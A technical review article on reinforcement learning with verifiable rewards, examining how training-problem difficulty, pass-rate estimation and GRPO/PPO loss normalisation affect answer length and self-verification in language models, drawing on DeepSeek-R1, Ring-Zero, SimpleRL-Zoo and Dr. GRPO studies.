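# How the difficulty and type of training problems shape the reasoning behaviour that reinforcement learning produces

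## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and how reasoning behaviour is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics with a numerical answer or programming tasks with test cases. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The method drew wide attention after *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started as a base model, meaning one pretrained on text but not yet tuned to follow instructions or to reason at length. RLVR raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

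During training, the model's answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check results it had already reached (verification), to abandon a line of reasoning and return to an earlier point (backtracking), and to reconsider its approach. Researchers often group these behaviours under the name reflection. DeepSeek-AI had not asked for them. It rewarded correct answers and a prescribed output format, and gave the model no worked reasoning to imitate. Other groups have since seen similar changes in other models, though not in all of them and not on every set of problems. Researchers disagree about how far the problems themselves determine which behaviours appear, and much of the disagreement is about details of the training step and what counts as a behaviour.

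### One training step

At each training step, DeepSeek-AI used a batch of 32 problems and sampled 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. Each attempt was limited to 32,768 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model writes), and later in training to 65,536. A rule-based checker then scored each attempt. In mathematics it extracted the final answer from a fixed place, such as a box, and compared it with the known one; in programming it ran the code against test cases. Attempts that enclosed their reasoning in the required tags earned a second reward of equal weight. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with a simpler version of this method. They sampled 8 attempts per problem, limited each to 8,192 tokens, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.

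The raw reward does not settle how strongly to reinforce an attempt, since a correct answer to a problem that the model always solves carries no information. The algorithm works instead with the advantage, which is how much better or worse an attempt scored than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, takes the expectation from a separately learned estimate. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which both teams used, drops that estimate and compares the attempts at one problem with each other. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i has the advantage

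$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share p of the group correct, this works out at √((1−p)/p) for each correct attempt and −√(p/(1−p)) for each wrong one. A group of 8 gives these values:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
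|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The rows in between show that a lone success on a hard problem gets a large positive advantage, while a success on a problem the model nearly always solves gets a small one. On the easier problem, the rare failure has the largest advantage in absolute terms, and it is negative.

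At the end of the step, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens from attempts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage less probable. It limits how much a single update can gain by shifting any one token. Every token in an attempt carries the same advantage, so if a correct attempt includes a check by substitution, training reinforces the check along with the rest of the attempt, whether or not the check helped. A behaviour that is not directly rewarded can therefore spread if it appears more often in the correct attempts at a problem than in the wrong ones.

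### Difficulty depends on the model

In RLVR, a problem's difficulty is measured by its pass rate, the share of a given model's attempts that are correct. A problem with a low pass rate is hard for that model at that point in its training. *SPEED-RL* (2025) reports results for 1,000 problems drawn at random from a widely used mathematics training set, with 50 attempts at each. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed every attempt on about 34% of the problems, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so on 25.8%. Differences between model families can be much larger. Zeng and colleagues tested two models of about the same size, before any reinforcement learning, on the same 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 4.2% for Mistral-7B and 64.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

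Human-assigned difficulty levels measure how hard problems are for people. The best-known levels in this field come from the MATH dataset of 12,500 high-school competition problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) gives each problem a level from 1 to 5, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an online community for competition mathematics. Level 1 is for the problems people find easiest in a subject, and level 5 is for the hardest. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are often level 5. Because the scale is set within each subject, level 3 problems in prealgebra and precalculus need not be equally hard, even for people.

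Human difficulty ratings of this kind predict model failures poorly. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied item response theory to the results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks. This method, from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, questions with more solution steps tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of 0.49), but on MATH the same correlation was −0.08. The correlation between school grade and difficulty for models was weak on ARC, a set of science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. *RIDE* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for AoPS levels themselves, based on 35 models' answers to 2,000 questions.

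Many experiments sort problems by how hard they are for people, which may not match how hard they are for the model being trained. Zeng and colleagues built three training sets of about 8,000 problems each: Easy (GSM8K and MATH level 1), Medium (MATH levels 1 to 4) and Hard (MATH levels 3 to 5). Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward on the Hard set, whereas Qwen-2.5-7B could probably solve a good share of it before training began.

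Researchers estimate pass rates from few attempts, so the estimates are noisy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses eight attempts per problem and calls a problem easy if all eight succeed, hard if none does, and medium otherwise. But if the model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing all eight attempts, so luck largely decides whether that problem is labelled hard or medium. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly selected the problems with a pass rate of at most 0.1 from a set of 1,023 MATH problems, each time using fresh attempts by a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They measured the agreement between two selections by dividing the number of problems in both by the number in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they projected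 that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts per problem.

Pass rates are no more reliable at the extremes, so labels such as "unsolvable" and "mastered" are best read as rough estimates. Of 218 problems that Chakma and colleagues had set aside because no attempt earned a reward during training, the model solved 116 at least once in a later round of 128 attempts. *Hard or Just Unreached?* (2026) reports that six deterministically generated attempts solved 10 to 29% of the problems that six random samples had all failed, using the same amount of compute. At the easy end, *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares two problems that both had a perfect pass rate in the last round of training. Over 32 new attempts, accuracy was 1.0 on one and 0.69 on the other.

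### Why pipelines drop very easy and impossible problems

A group with identical rewards takes as much compute to generate as any other, but its rewards give the model nothing to learn from. A group of 8 contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸, where p is now the true pass rate. This probability is above 99% at a pass rate of 0.5, about 57% at 0.1 or 0.9, and about 8% at 0.01. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) shows that a pass rate of 0.5 maximises both this probability and the number of success–failure pairs in a group.

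*SRPO* (2025), from the Kwaipilot team at Kuaishou, reports that nearly half the groups in its training run were wasted because their rewards were identical, typically because the model had mastered the easier problems. As the model improves, the share of problems it always solves grows, so fewer problems inform each update and the updates become noisier. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems until the batch is filled with ones that show mixed results. Dynamic sampling was the last in a series of changes to plain GRPO, and adding it raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

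Many teams also filter problems before training or between training stages. The recipe in *VeriGraph* (2026), for a data-analysis model, is to make 8 attempts at each problem and keep the problems with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers refiltered their problems between major stages using its current version, so the minimum difficulty rose as the model improved. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) calls this practice routine and compares the discarded problems to exam questions that everybody passes or everybody fails, which don't distinguish between candidates.

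The Kwaipilot team removed problems that the model always solved but kept those it never solved, because a better model might solve them later. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, also kept unsolved problems. When they retried 256 of them with a cap of up to 42,000 tokens instead of 16,000, a significant fraction became solvable, so a pass rate of zero can reflect the token cap as much as the problem. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects to filtering itself. It argues that with a fixed number of attempts per problem, discarding groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails confines training to a narrow band of medium-difficulty problems and neglects hard ones, which would need more attempts to produce a single success. According to Bounhar and colleagues, models trained without easy problems write longer answers than they need to.

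### Measuring length and reflection

Most studies report the mean length of answers, which is easy to compute but also easy to misread. The mean over a training batch changes when the mix of problems changes, even if the answers to each problem stay the same. It also depends on the token cap. The length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers jumped at step 8,200 of about 10,400, when DeepSeek-AI doubled the cap, and accuracy jumped with it. In addition, *DAPO* reports that excessively long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words.

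Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the share of answers cut off by the cap separately from the mean length of answers that ended normally. In most of their models, the cut-off share stayed below 5% while normally ending answers lengthened, which suggests real growth. Mistral-7B had a high cut-off share and an erratic normal length, and when the researchers read its answers, they found incoherent text in a mixture of languages. The mean length across all answers would have shown only an increase. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose context window holds just 4,000 tokens, swings in overall mean length came mainly from the cut-off share, and the length of normally ending answers barely changed. One limitation is that the mean for normally ending answers excludes sound reasoning that reached the cap as well as incoherent text.

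Even reliable length figures do not show what the extra text contains. The quickest way to find out is to count particular words. DeepSeek-AI reported a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training and called it an "aha moment". The Kwaipilot team counted answers with expressions of rechecking ("double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe") or exploration ("another way"), and found that such answers became more frequent. However, words like "but" often appear in reasoning that revises nothing, and a model can check its work without using such words.

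The alternative is to have another language model read the answers. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label four behaviours in answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, and reported the share of answers that contained each:

- verification: systematically checking intermediate results;
- backtracking: noticing an error and explicitly revising the method;
- subgoal setting: breaking the problem into smaller steps;
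- enumeration: working through all the cases or possibilities.

Only verification and backtracking are reflection in the usual sense. Subgoal setting and enumeration can rise in a model that never doubts itself.

The two methods gave different results for the same training run. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the share of answers containing words such as "recheck", "wait", "alternatively" and "however" stayed low and nearly flat, while the behaviours that GPT-4o labelled rose markedly. Zeng and colleagues read the labelled answers and found many that contained real checks but none of these words, including one that recomputed a dot product before using it. They concluded that keyword counts correlate only weakly with verification and reflection. This is good reason to doubt that a flat keyword curve shows no change in reasoning behaviour, and some reason to doubt rising curves as well.

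The instructions asked GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors", which may have encouraged generous labels. A review of the answers it had labelled could not reveal behaviours it had missed. The score also counts an answer with one check the same as an answer with twenty, and does not record whether any check changed the result. Still, the labels showed that answers from most of the Qwen2.5 models grew longer without any rise in self-reflection, which answer length alone could not have shown.

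### Three explanations and where they part

There are three competing explanations for the longer, more reflective answers. The first is that hard problems call for checking and backtracking, so attempts that include them succeed more often and training reinforces them. DeepSeek-AI interpreted its own results in much this way. The second is that the algorithm lengthens answers, whether or not the extra text helps, because of how it spreads penalties over long and short failed attempts. *DAPO* attributes this fault in part to the original GRPO loss. The third is that the base model already had these behaviours from pretraining and RLVR mostly makes them more frequent, as Zeng and colleagues suspect of the Qwen models.

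The accounts can all be partly true, since a behaviour has to occur before training can reinforce it, and the algorithm determines how strongly it is reinforced. But they lead to different predictions. If the demand account is right, changing only the difficulty of the problems should change how much a model reflects, and any added reflection should raise accuracy. If the by-product account is right, responses should lengthen less on the same problems once the loss treats long and short failures equally. If the behaviours come from pretraining, they should appear in the base model's attempts before reinforcement learning begins, and two base models trained on identical problems should end up reasoning differently.

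## The view that hard problems call forth longer and more careful reasoning

On this view, checking and backtracking spread during training when a model's first try often fails. An attempt that catches its mistake and starts again then succeeds more often than one that stops, so training reinforces it. On problems the model nearly always solves at the first try, a check rarely changes the result.

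### The length curve of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known evidence is that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers to its training problems grew steadily longer on average over 10,400 steps, although neither of its two rewards depended on length. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the original paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth to the model's own adaptation "rather than external modifications". Doubling the token cap at step 8,200 was an external modification, but it cannot explain the growth before that step.

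During training, accuracy rose most on the problems that people find hardest. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model soon reached 90 to 95% on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH dataset and stayed there. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. The later gains, made while answers were lengthening, therefore came mainly from harder problems. The view predicts this, but the gains could hardly have come from anywhere else, since the easier levels had little room left for improvement.

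DeepSeek-AI also counted ten words that three people picked as signs of reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, near when the length cap doubled. Longer answers contain more words of most kinds, so part of the rise would probably have occurred without any change in how the model reasons.

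Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that the key to unlocking it is "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier and sufficient computational resources". They therefore credit both pretraining, which supplies the potential, and hard problems, which bring it out. A single run on one collection of problems cannot show how much the difficulty contributed, because there is no curve for the same model on easier problems for comparison. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which had further training after the R1-Zero experiment, uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still reasons excessively on some simple questions.

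### Ring-Zero and rising difficulty

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report a similar curve from a later, much larger run. They trained a base model with a trillion parameters, again rewarding only correctness and format. They used relatively simple problems for the first 2,800 steps and harder ones after that. Answers grew longer in both phases, and after 3,600 steps the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024.

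The team concludes that problems must get harder as the model improves, and that too many trivial problems waste compute and stall learning. In its own collection of mathematics problems, 67.6% needed no more than about 4,000 tokens for a correct solution, so a training set with the same proportions would be mostly easy problems. Because this figure measures difficulty by the length of a correct solution, it assumes that harder problems take longer answers and cannot be used as evidence that they do.

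The curve has the same weakness as DeepSeek-AI's, because other things changed along with difficulty. The team started with a cap of 4,000 tokens and doubled it every 800 steps up to 64,000, so the last doubling came at step 3,200, only 400 steps after the switch to harder problems. The first stage also used a loss chosen because it encourages long answers. An experiment to isolate difficulty would have to vary the problems while holding the cap and the loss fixed.

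A later stage of the same project gives better evidence that long reasoning helps with hard problems. The researchers sorted problems into three tiers of difficulty, each with its own token cap and instruction, so that users could choose how long the finished model reasons. The model averaged 2,353 tokens in short mode and 20,817 in long mode. On AIME 2024, long mode scored 11 percentage points higher than short mode's 82.3%. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a harder student competition, the gain was 26 points, from 52.5% to 78.4%. Because the modes were also trained on different problems, the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

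Tang and colleagues also print examples of careful checking. In one, the model calculates the volume of liquid in a partly filled horizontal tank, compares its result with a known formula and then rechecks an integral. The examples do not show how often this happened. The team also reports that a 104-billion-parameter model verified its work only with a specially designed reward, whereas the trillion-parameter model did so without one. This suggests that hard problems alone were not enough to produce verification in the smaller model.

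### When a second try pays

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, can tell without error whether its answer is right, and may try once more if it is wrong. Its chance of success is then p + (1−p)p. The retry adds p(1−p), the probability that the first try fails and the second succeeds, so checking and retrying should help most when p = 1/2.

| Pass rate of a single try | Pass rate with one retry | Gain from one retry | Gain from up to nine retries |
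|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

One retry raises the chance of success most when the pass rate is 0.5. It helps less at a pass rate of 0.02 than at 0.9, because at 0.02 the second try nearly always fails too. The view therefore predicts the most reflection on problems of medium difficulty and little on the hardest ones. When an answer has room for nine retries, the gain peaks at a pass rate of about 0.23, so a higher token cap could make reflection worthwhile on harder problems.

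GRPO's advantage calculation shrinks the differences between problems but keeps their order, so the one-retry peak stays where it is. If only a few attempts in a large group include a retry, the standard deviation of the rewards is about √(p(1−p)) at a pass rate of p. Dividing the gain by this gives attempts with a retry an average advantage of about √(p(1−p)), which is 0.30 at a pass rate of 0.9, 0.50 at 0.5, 0.40 at 0.2 and 0.14 at 0.02. In practice the hardest problems contribute even less, because at a pass rate of 0.02 about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt.

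The assumptions in this illustration are generous. Real models check their work imperfectly, a second try often repeats the error of the first, and each retry uses tokens that count towards the cap.

### Small transformers that can check or skip

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied the mechanism under much more tightly controlled conditions. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, from scratch to multiply integers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and used no natural language. A step in multiplication sets one digit of a factor to zero and adds the matching partial product to a running total; a step in Sudoku fills in some blank cells. After a step, the model can label it right or wrong. If the model labels it wrong, the step is discarded and the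 model samples another from the same position.

The models first learned to solve problems by imitating worked examples, then learned to check steps from labels assigned by a rule-based program. The researchers then applied GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers. To make verification optional, they included equal numbers of examples with a full check and with an empty one. This let them measure reflection as the share of steps the model checked, which avoids the problems of counting words or asking another model to judge. For multiplication, they defined difficulty by the number of digits in the larger factor and trained on easy problems (1 to 5 digits) and hard ones (6 to 8 digits) together.

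Whether GRPO increased reflection depended on the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are during training. At a temperature of 1.25, the 4-million-parameter model checked its multiplication steps far more often after training, especially on problems with many digits. At a temperature of 1, it still checked few steps after training on the same problems. At 1.25, reflection also rose strongly in the 16-million-parameter model but not much in the smallest model, whose accuracy had not benefited from checks and retries before GRPO.

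Yu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning encourages reflection when the model can find correct solutions by exploring. This fits the retry calculation, in which a second try needs a real chance of success. Temperature plausibly has an effect because, with less randomness, a new sample from the same position is more likely to repeat the rejected step. Reflection rose most on harder problems, which supports the view, but the experiment also shows that hard problems alone are not enough.

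The reliability of the check matters as much. A check can reject a correct step (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Let e₋ and e₊ be the rates of these two errors, as shares of the correct and the wrong steps respectively. Yu and colleagues prove, for a simplified task with unlimited retries, that checking raises accuracy exactly when e₋ + e₊ is below 1, which only requires the check to be better than guessing. But false negatives are expensive, because the model has to redo correct work. If it proposes a correct step with probability μ and the problem needs n steps, the expected number of steps it has to generate is

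$$\bar{T} = \frac{n}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)e_+}$$

The researchers then set the error rates themselves. Whenever the 4-million-parameter multiplication model checked a step, they replaced its verdict with that of an expert program to which they had added random errors. They kept the false positive rate at 0.1. After 25 passes of GRPO training, the model was checking 59.8% of its steps when the false negative rate was 0.1, but 0.0% when it was 0.4.

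The formula helps to explain this result. If a model proposes a correct step 80% of the time, about 97% of the steps it accepts are correct with the more reliable check, and 96% with the less reliable one. However, the model has to generate 1.35 steps for every step needed with the more reliable check, and 2.0 with the less reliable one. Given unlimited retries, either check would make the model much more accurate. In training, where the number of steps was limited, the model stopped using the less reliable check altogether. The problems were equally hard in both cases, so difficulty cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

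More reflection did not mean better checking, either. In models that had to check every step, GRPO tended to lower the false negative rate and raise the false positive rate. Among the 25 results in which false negatives fell by more than 5 percentage points, false positives rose in 20. The models had mostly become more likely to accept their own steps, whether right or wrong. Both error rates fell together only on easy problems or where false negatives were already rare. Accuracy rose by at least 3 points in 24 of 42 comparisons on hard problems within the range of the training set, but by at least 1 point in only 8 of 42 on problems harder than any in training.

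Yu and colleagues also tested a form of backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier position after a set number of rejected tries. In Sudoku this worked better than retrying the current step, but in multiplication it gave no advantage. A mistake in Sudoku often visibly breaks a rule, whereas a wrong running total is hard to spot without redoing the sum. The models compared had not yet gone through GRPO, so the results show where backtracking is useful but not that reinforcement learning teaches it there.

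These models had already learned from labelled examples how to verify, so the study shows only how reinforcement learning changes the frequency of an existing behaviour. Language models can check their work in many ways besides labelling a step right or wrong, and Yu and colleagues leave open how far their results generalize.

### Longer answers without better accuracy

If answers lengthen because problems require it, the extra text should improve accuracy. Tang and colleagues found several cases in which it helped little or not at all, mostly in tests on their 104-billion-parameter model. Answers to simple questions that the model already got right at the first attempt kept getting longer as training went on, which the researchers call "length inertia". When they raised the token cap from 16,000 to 32,000, answers became nearly twice as long, but the reward was only marginally higher. In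 another test, a loosely specified answer format made responses grow rapidly with no gain in reward, because the model was adding garbled text after its answer.

Defenders of this view can reply that habits learned on hard problems carry over to easy ones. A model that has learned to check its work because checking often helps may keep checking when it doesn't. That could explain length inertia and the excessive reasoning that remains in DeepSeek-R1. It does not explain why a higher cap nearly doubles the length of answers for so little benefit.

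Another of the team's comparisons, which trained the same base model with two versions of the loss, is even harder to reconcile with the view. Answers grew substantially longer when every token had the same weight, so that long answers counted for more in total, but answer length stayed flat when every answer had the same total weight. If problem difficulty were driving the growth, answers should have lengthened in both runs. The result supports the explanation that the algorithm itself lengthens answers, at least for this model.

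A model can reason more carefully without writing longer responses, since it can check more and ramble less in the same number of tokens. It can also improve on hard problems without longer responses. In the second stage of the trillion-parameter run, the team gave every answer equal weight to stop uncontrolled growth in response length, and accuracy on AIME 2026 still rose from 88.1% to 92.5%.

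## The view that answers lengthen because of how failures are penalised

Most implementations of RLVR penalise each token of a long failed attempt less than each token of a short one. On the by-product account, answers lengthen because this shifts a model that often fails towards longer failures. Hard problems matter on this view too, but only because they produce more failures.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that answers lengthen because of how training computes its loss, the quantity it minimises. They accept that longer answers sometimes help, but say that the penalty for failure lengthens answers first. A longer answer then occasionally reaches the right result, and training reinforces that result and all the text before it.

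They also note that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small reasoning model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, its correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. But harder problems tend to take more text and to produce more failures, so the gap does not show that length causes errors.

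### The cost of a long failure under PPO

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate after each token what reward the attempt will earn. A token's advantage is a weighted sum of the later changes in that estimate, ending with the gap between the actual reward and the last estimate. Each weight shrinks by a factor λ for every token between the change and the token whose advantage is being computed. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, the final gap has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier, so nearly all of the penalty for a wrong answer falls on its last hundred tokens.

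Call the final gap R. Over all the tokens of a long answer, its weights add up to 1/(1−λ), which is 20 at λ = 0.95, however long the answer is. The implementation then averages over the T tokens of the answer. For λ below 1, Fatemi and colleagues therefore find that the average loss is, up to a positive factor,

$$L_{\text{avg}} \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error term that depends on how much the value estimate changes from one token to the next. With λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 for a failure of 1,000 tokens and 0.0025 for one of 4,000 tokens, so the long failure costs a quarter as much. For a success with R = 1, the figures are −0.02 and −0.005, and the shorter answer has the lower loss.

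The T in the formula comes from averaging the token losses. If the implementation summed them instead, the penalty for a failure would be 10 at either length. PPO's original objective does not divide by answer length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, checked five open-source implementations and found that all of them do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same fixed length.

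R also depends on the value model's estimate, not only on the reward. If the value model learns that attempts at a problem always fail, its estimate approaches −0.5 and R approaches zero. At an estimate of −0.45, a failure of 1,000 tokens would be penalised by 0.001 instead of 0.01. Fatemi and colleagues argue that a penalty for moving away from earlier estimates keeps the estimate from reaching −0.5. That would preserve the direction of the effect, but not necessarily much of its size.

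### Four problems that the model never solved

To test the argument, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four OlympiadBench problems that the model had failed every time, even with extensive sampling. A correct answer would have earned 1, but every attempt earned −0.5, the reward for a wrong answer in the required box. With a cap of 20,000 tokens, answers grew longer as the loss fell.

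Since no attempt succeeded, training cannot have reinforced longer reasoning because it worked. This is strong evidence that answers can lengthen for reasons other than the demands of the problem. Fatemi and colleagues also treat the close relationship between loss and length as direct evidence that minimising the loss drove the growth. But when the reward is constant, their formula makes the loss fall whenever answers lengthen, whatever the cause. A second run on the same problems, with the token losses summed instead of averaged, would have been a better test.

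The formula also predicts that answers will shorten once successes are common enough, and they did in the team's runs on small sets of AIME problems that the model could sometimes solve.

### PPO runs that do not fit the formula

At λ = 1, the main term no longer depends on answer length, so the loss is about −R for both short and long failures, but the error term can now grow with length. When Fatemi and colleagues tried this setting on four unsolved problems, the targets for the value model began to grow exponentially around step 100. They recommend keeping λ below 1.

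Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used λ = 1 without such trouble. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of four sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Answers lengthened at every size, although the team had filtered out problems with a pass rate of zero. The main term of the formula cannot explain this growth. But the team's code is one of the five implementations that divide by answer length, so how it spreads penalties over tokens may still have contributed.

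In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model on past AIME questions and other difficult problems with λ = 0.95. Answers became much shorter as soon as training started, and accuracy fell, although the formula predicts that frequent failures will lengthen answers at this value of λ.

The cause was the value model, which Yuan and colleagues had started from a reward model. The reward model was trained to score finished answers and gave low scores to unfinished ones. The value model's estimates therefore tended to rise as an answer went on, which gave early tokens a positive advantage unrelated to whether the answer was correct. In Fatemi and colleagues' formula, these increases are part of the error term, which here outweighed the main term. Training the value model properly beforehand, and using λ = 1 for its own targets, raised the AIME score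 from 5.6 to 49.0.

### GRPO and the probability of stopping

GRPO has no value model and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it needs a separate argument. Fatemi and colleagues prove a theorem about the last token of an attempt, the one that ends the answer. With all the earlier tokens held fixed, the loss falls if the model becomes less likely to stop at that point when the advantage is negative, or more likely to stop when it is positive. A failure therefore pushes the model to keep writing at the point where it had stopped.

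The same reasoning applies to every token in a failed attempt, because training makes all of them less probable. The stop token matters for length because any other token in its place makes the answer longer.

The theorem gives the direction for one attempt, but a group usually contains both successes and failures, and the advantages in any group add up to zero. With one correct attempt out of eight, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each, or −2.65 in total. With seven correct, the totals are the same. More failures therefore do not by themselves produce a stronger overall push against stopping. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set creates an implicit bias towards length because the model produces more wrong attempts, until it can solve most of the problems. This argument holds only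 if something else makes failures outweigh successes, and the usual candidate is the division by answer length.

### Dividing by answer length

The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over the group. An attempt's advantage is thus spread thinly over a long answer and thickly over a short one:

| Attempt in a group of 8 | Advantage | Weight per token at 1,000 tokens | Weight per token at 4,000 tokens |
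|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 of 8 correct | +2.65 | +0.00265 | +0.00066 |
| Wrong, 1 of 8 correct | −0.38 | −0.00038 | −0.00009 |
| Correct, 7 of 8 correct | +0.38 | +0.00038 | +0.00009 |
| Wrong, 7 of 8 correct | −2.65 | −0.00265 | −0.00066 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones and reinforces short correct answers more than long ones. Wrong answers should therefore get longer while correct ones stay short. Most attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so the average length would mainly reflect the length of the wrong answers.

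Two small comparisons fit this pattern. *R²PO* (2026) compares a model's answers to 100 GSM8K problems early and late in GRPO training. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

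Liu and colleagues propose a corrected loss, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant, such as the token cap, instead of the length of each answer, and does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on problems from MATH with both Dr. GRPO and ordinary GRPO. Under both losses, answers lengthened as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their length. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

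For a second experiment, the team further pretrained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and answer length rose together, much as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With the corrected loss, length grew much less, so what looks like a model learning to reason at length may partly be an effect of the loss.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of dividing by length, because the correction also removes the division by the standard deviation. This second change alters how much problems of different difficulty count. In a group of eight attempts, the advantage of a lone success falls from 2.65 to 0.875, while the advantage of a success on a problem with four correct attempts falls from 1 to 0.5. The ratio between the two advantages therefore drops from 2.65 to 1.75. This reduces the relative influence of the hardest and easiest problems, which could also affect length.

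Fatemi and colleagues reject the reasoning behind the correction, although they agree that GRPO favours longer answers after failure and shorter ones after success. They object that a longer answer increases both the sum of the token losses and the number that sum is divided by. These increases do roughly cancel in the total, so a failure with an advantage of −0.38 contributes about the same loss at 1,000 tokens as at 4,000. But Liu and colleagues' argument concerns how strongly training adjusts each token, which does depend on length. Dividing by length has approximately the same effect as giving each attempt a reward equal to its advantage divided by its length, so a long failure scores better than a short one.

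Fatemi and colleagues use the same division by length in another theorem. They show that when two correct answers have equal advantages, the shorter one usually receives the larger update at its first token, because its loss is divided by a smaller number. They also warn that removing the division could make the loss thousands of times larger, but dividing by a constant avoids that.

### Unsolvable problems under GRPO

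If every attempt at a problem earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and the theorem about stopping no longer applies. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same distilled model with GRPO on four OlympiadBench problems that it could not solve. The reward stayed at zero, and answers quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens.

Only the KL penalty was still active in the loss, and it grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that answer length collapsed because short answers incur a smaller penalty. This explanation is incomplete, because the penalty is zero for an unchanged model, and the starting model wrote long answers. Something else, perhaps noise in the updates, must have changed the model first.

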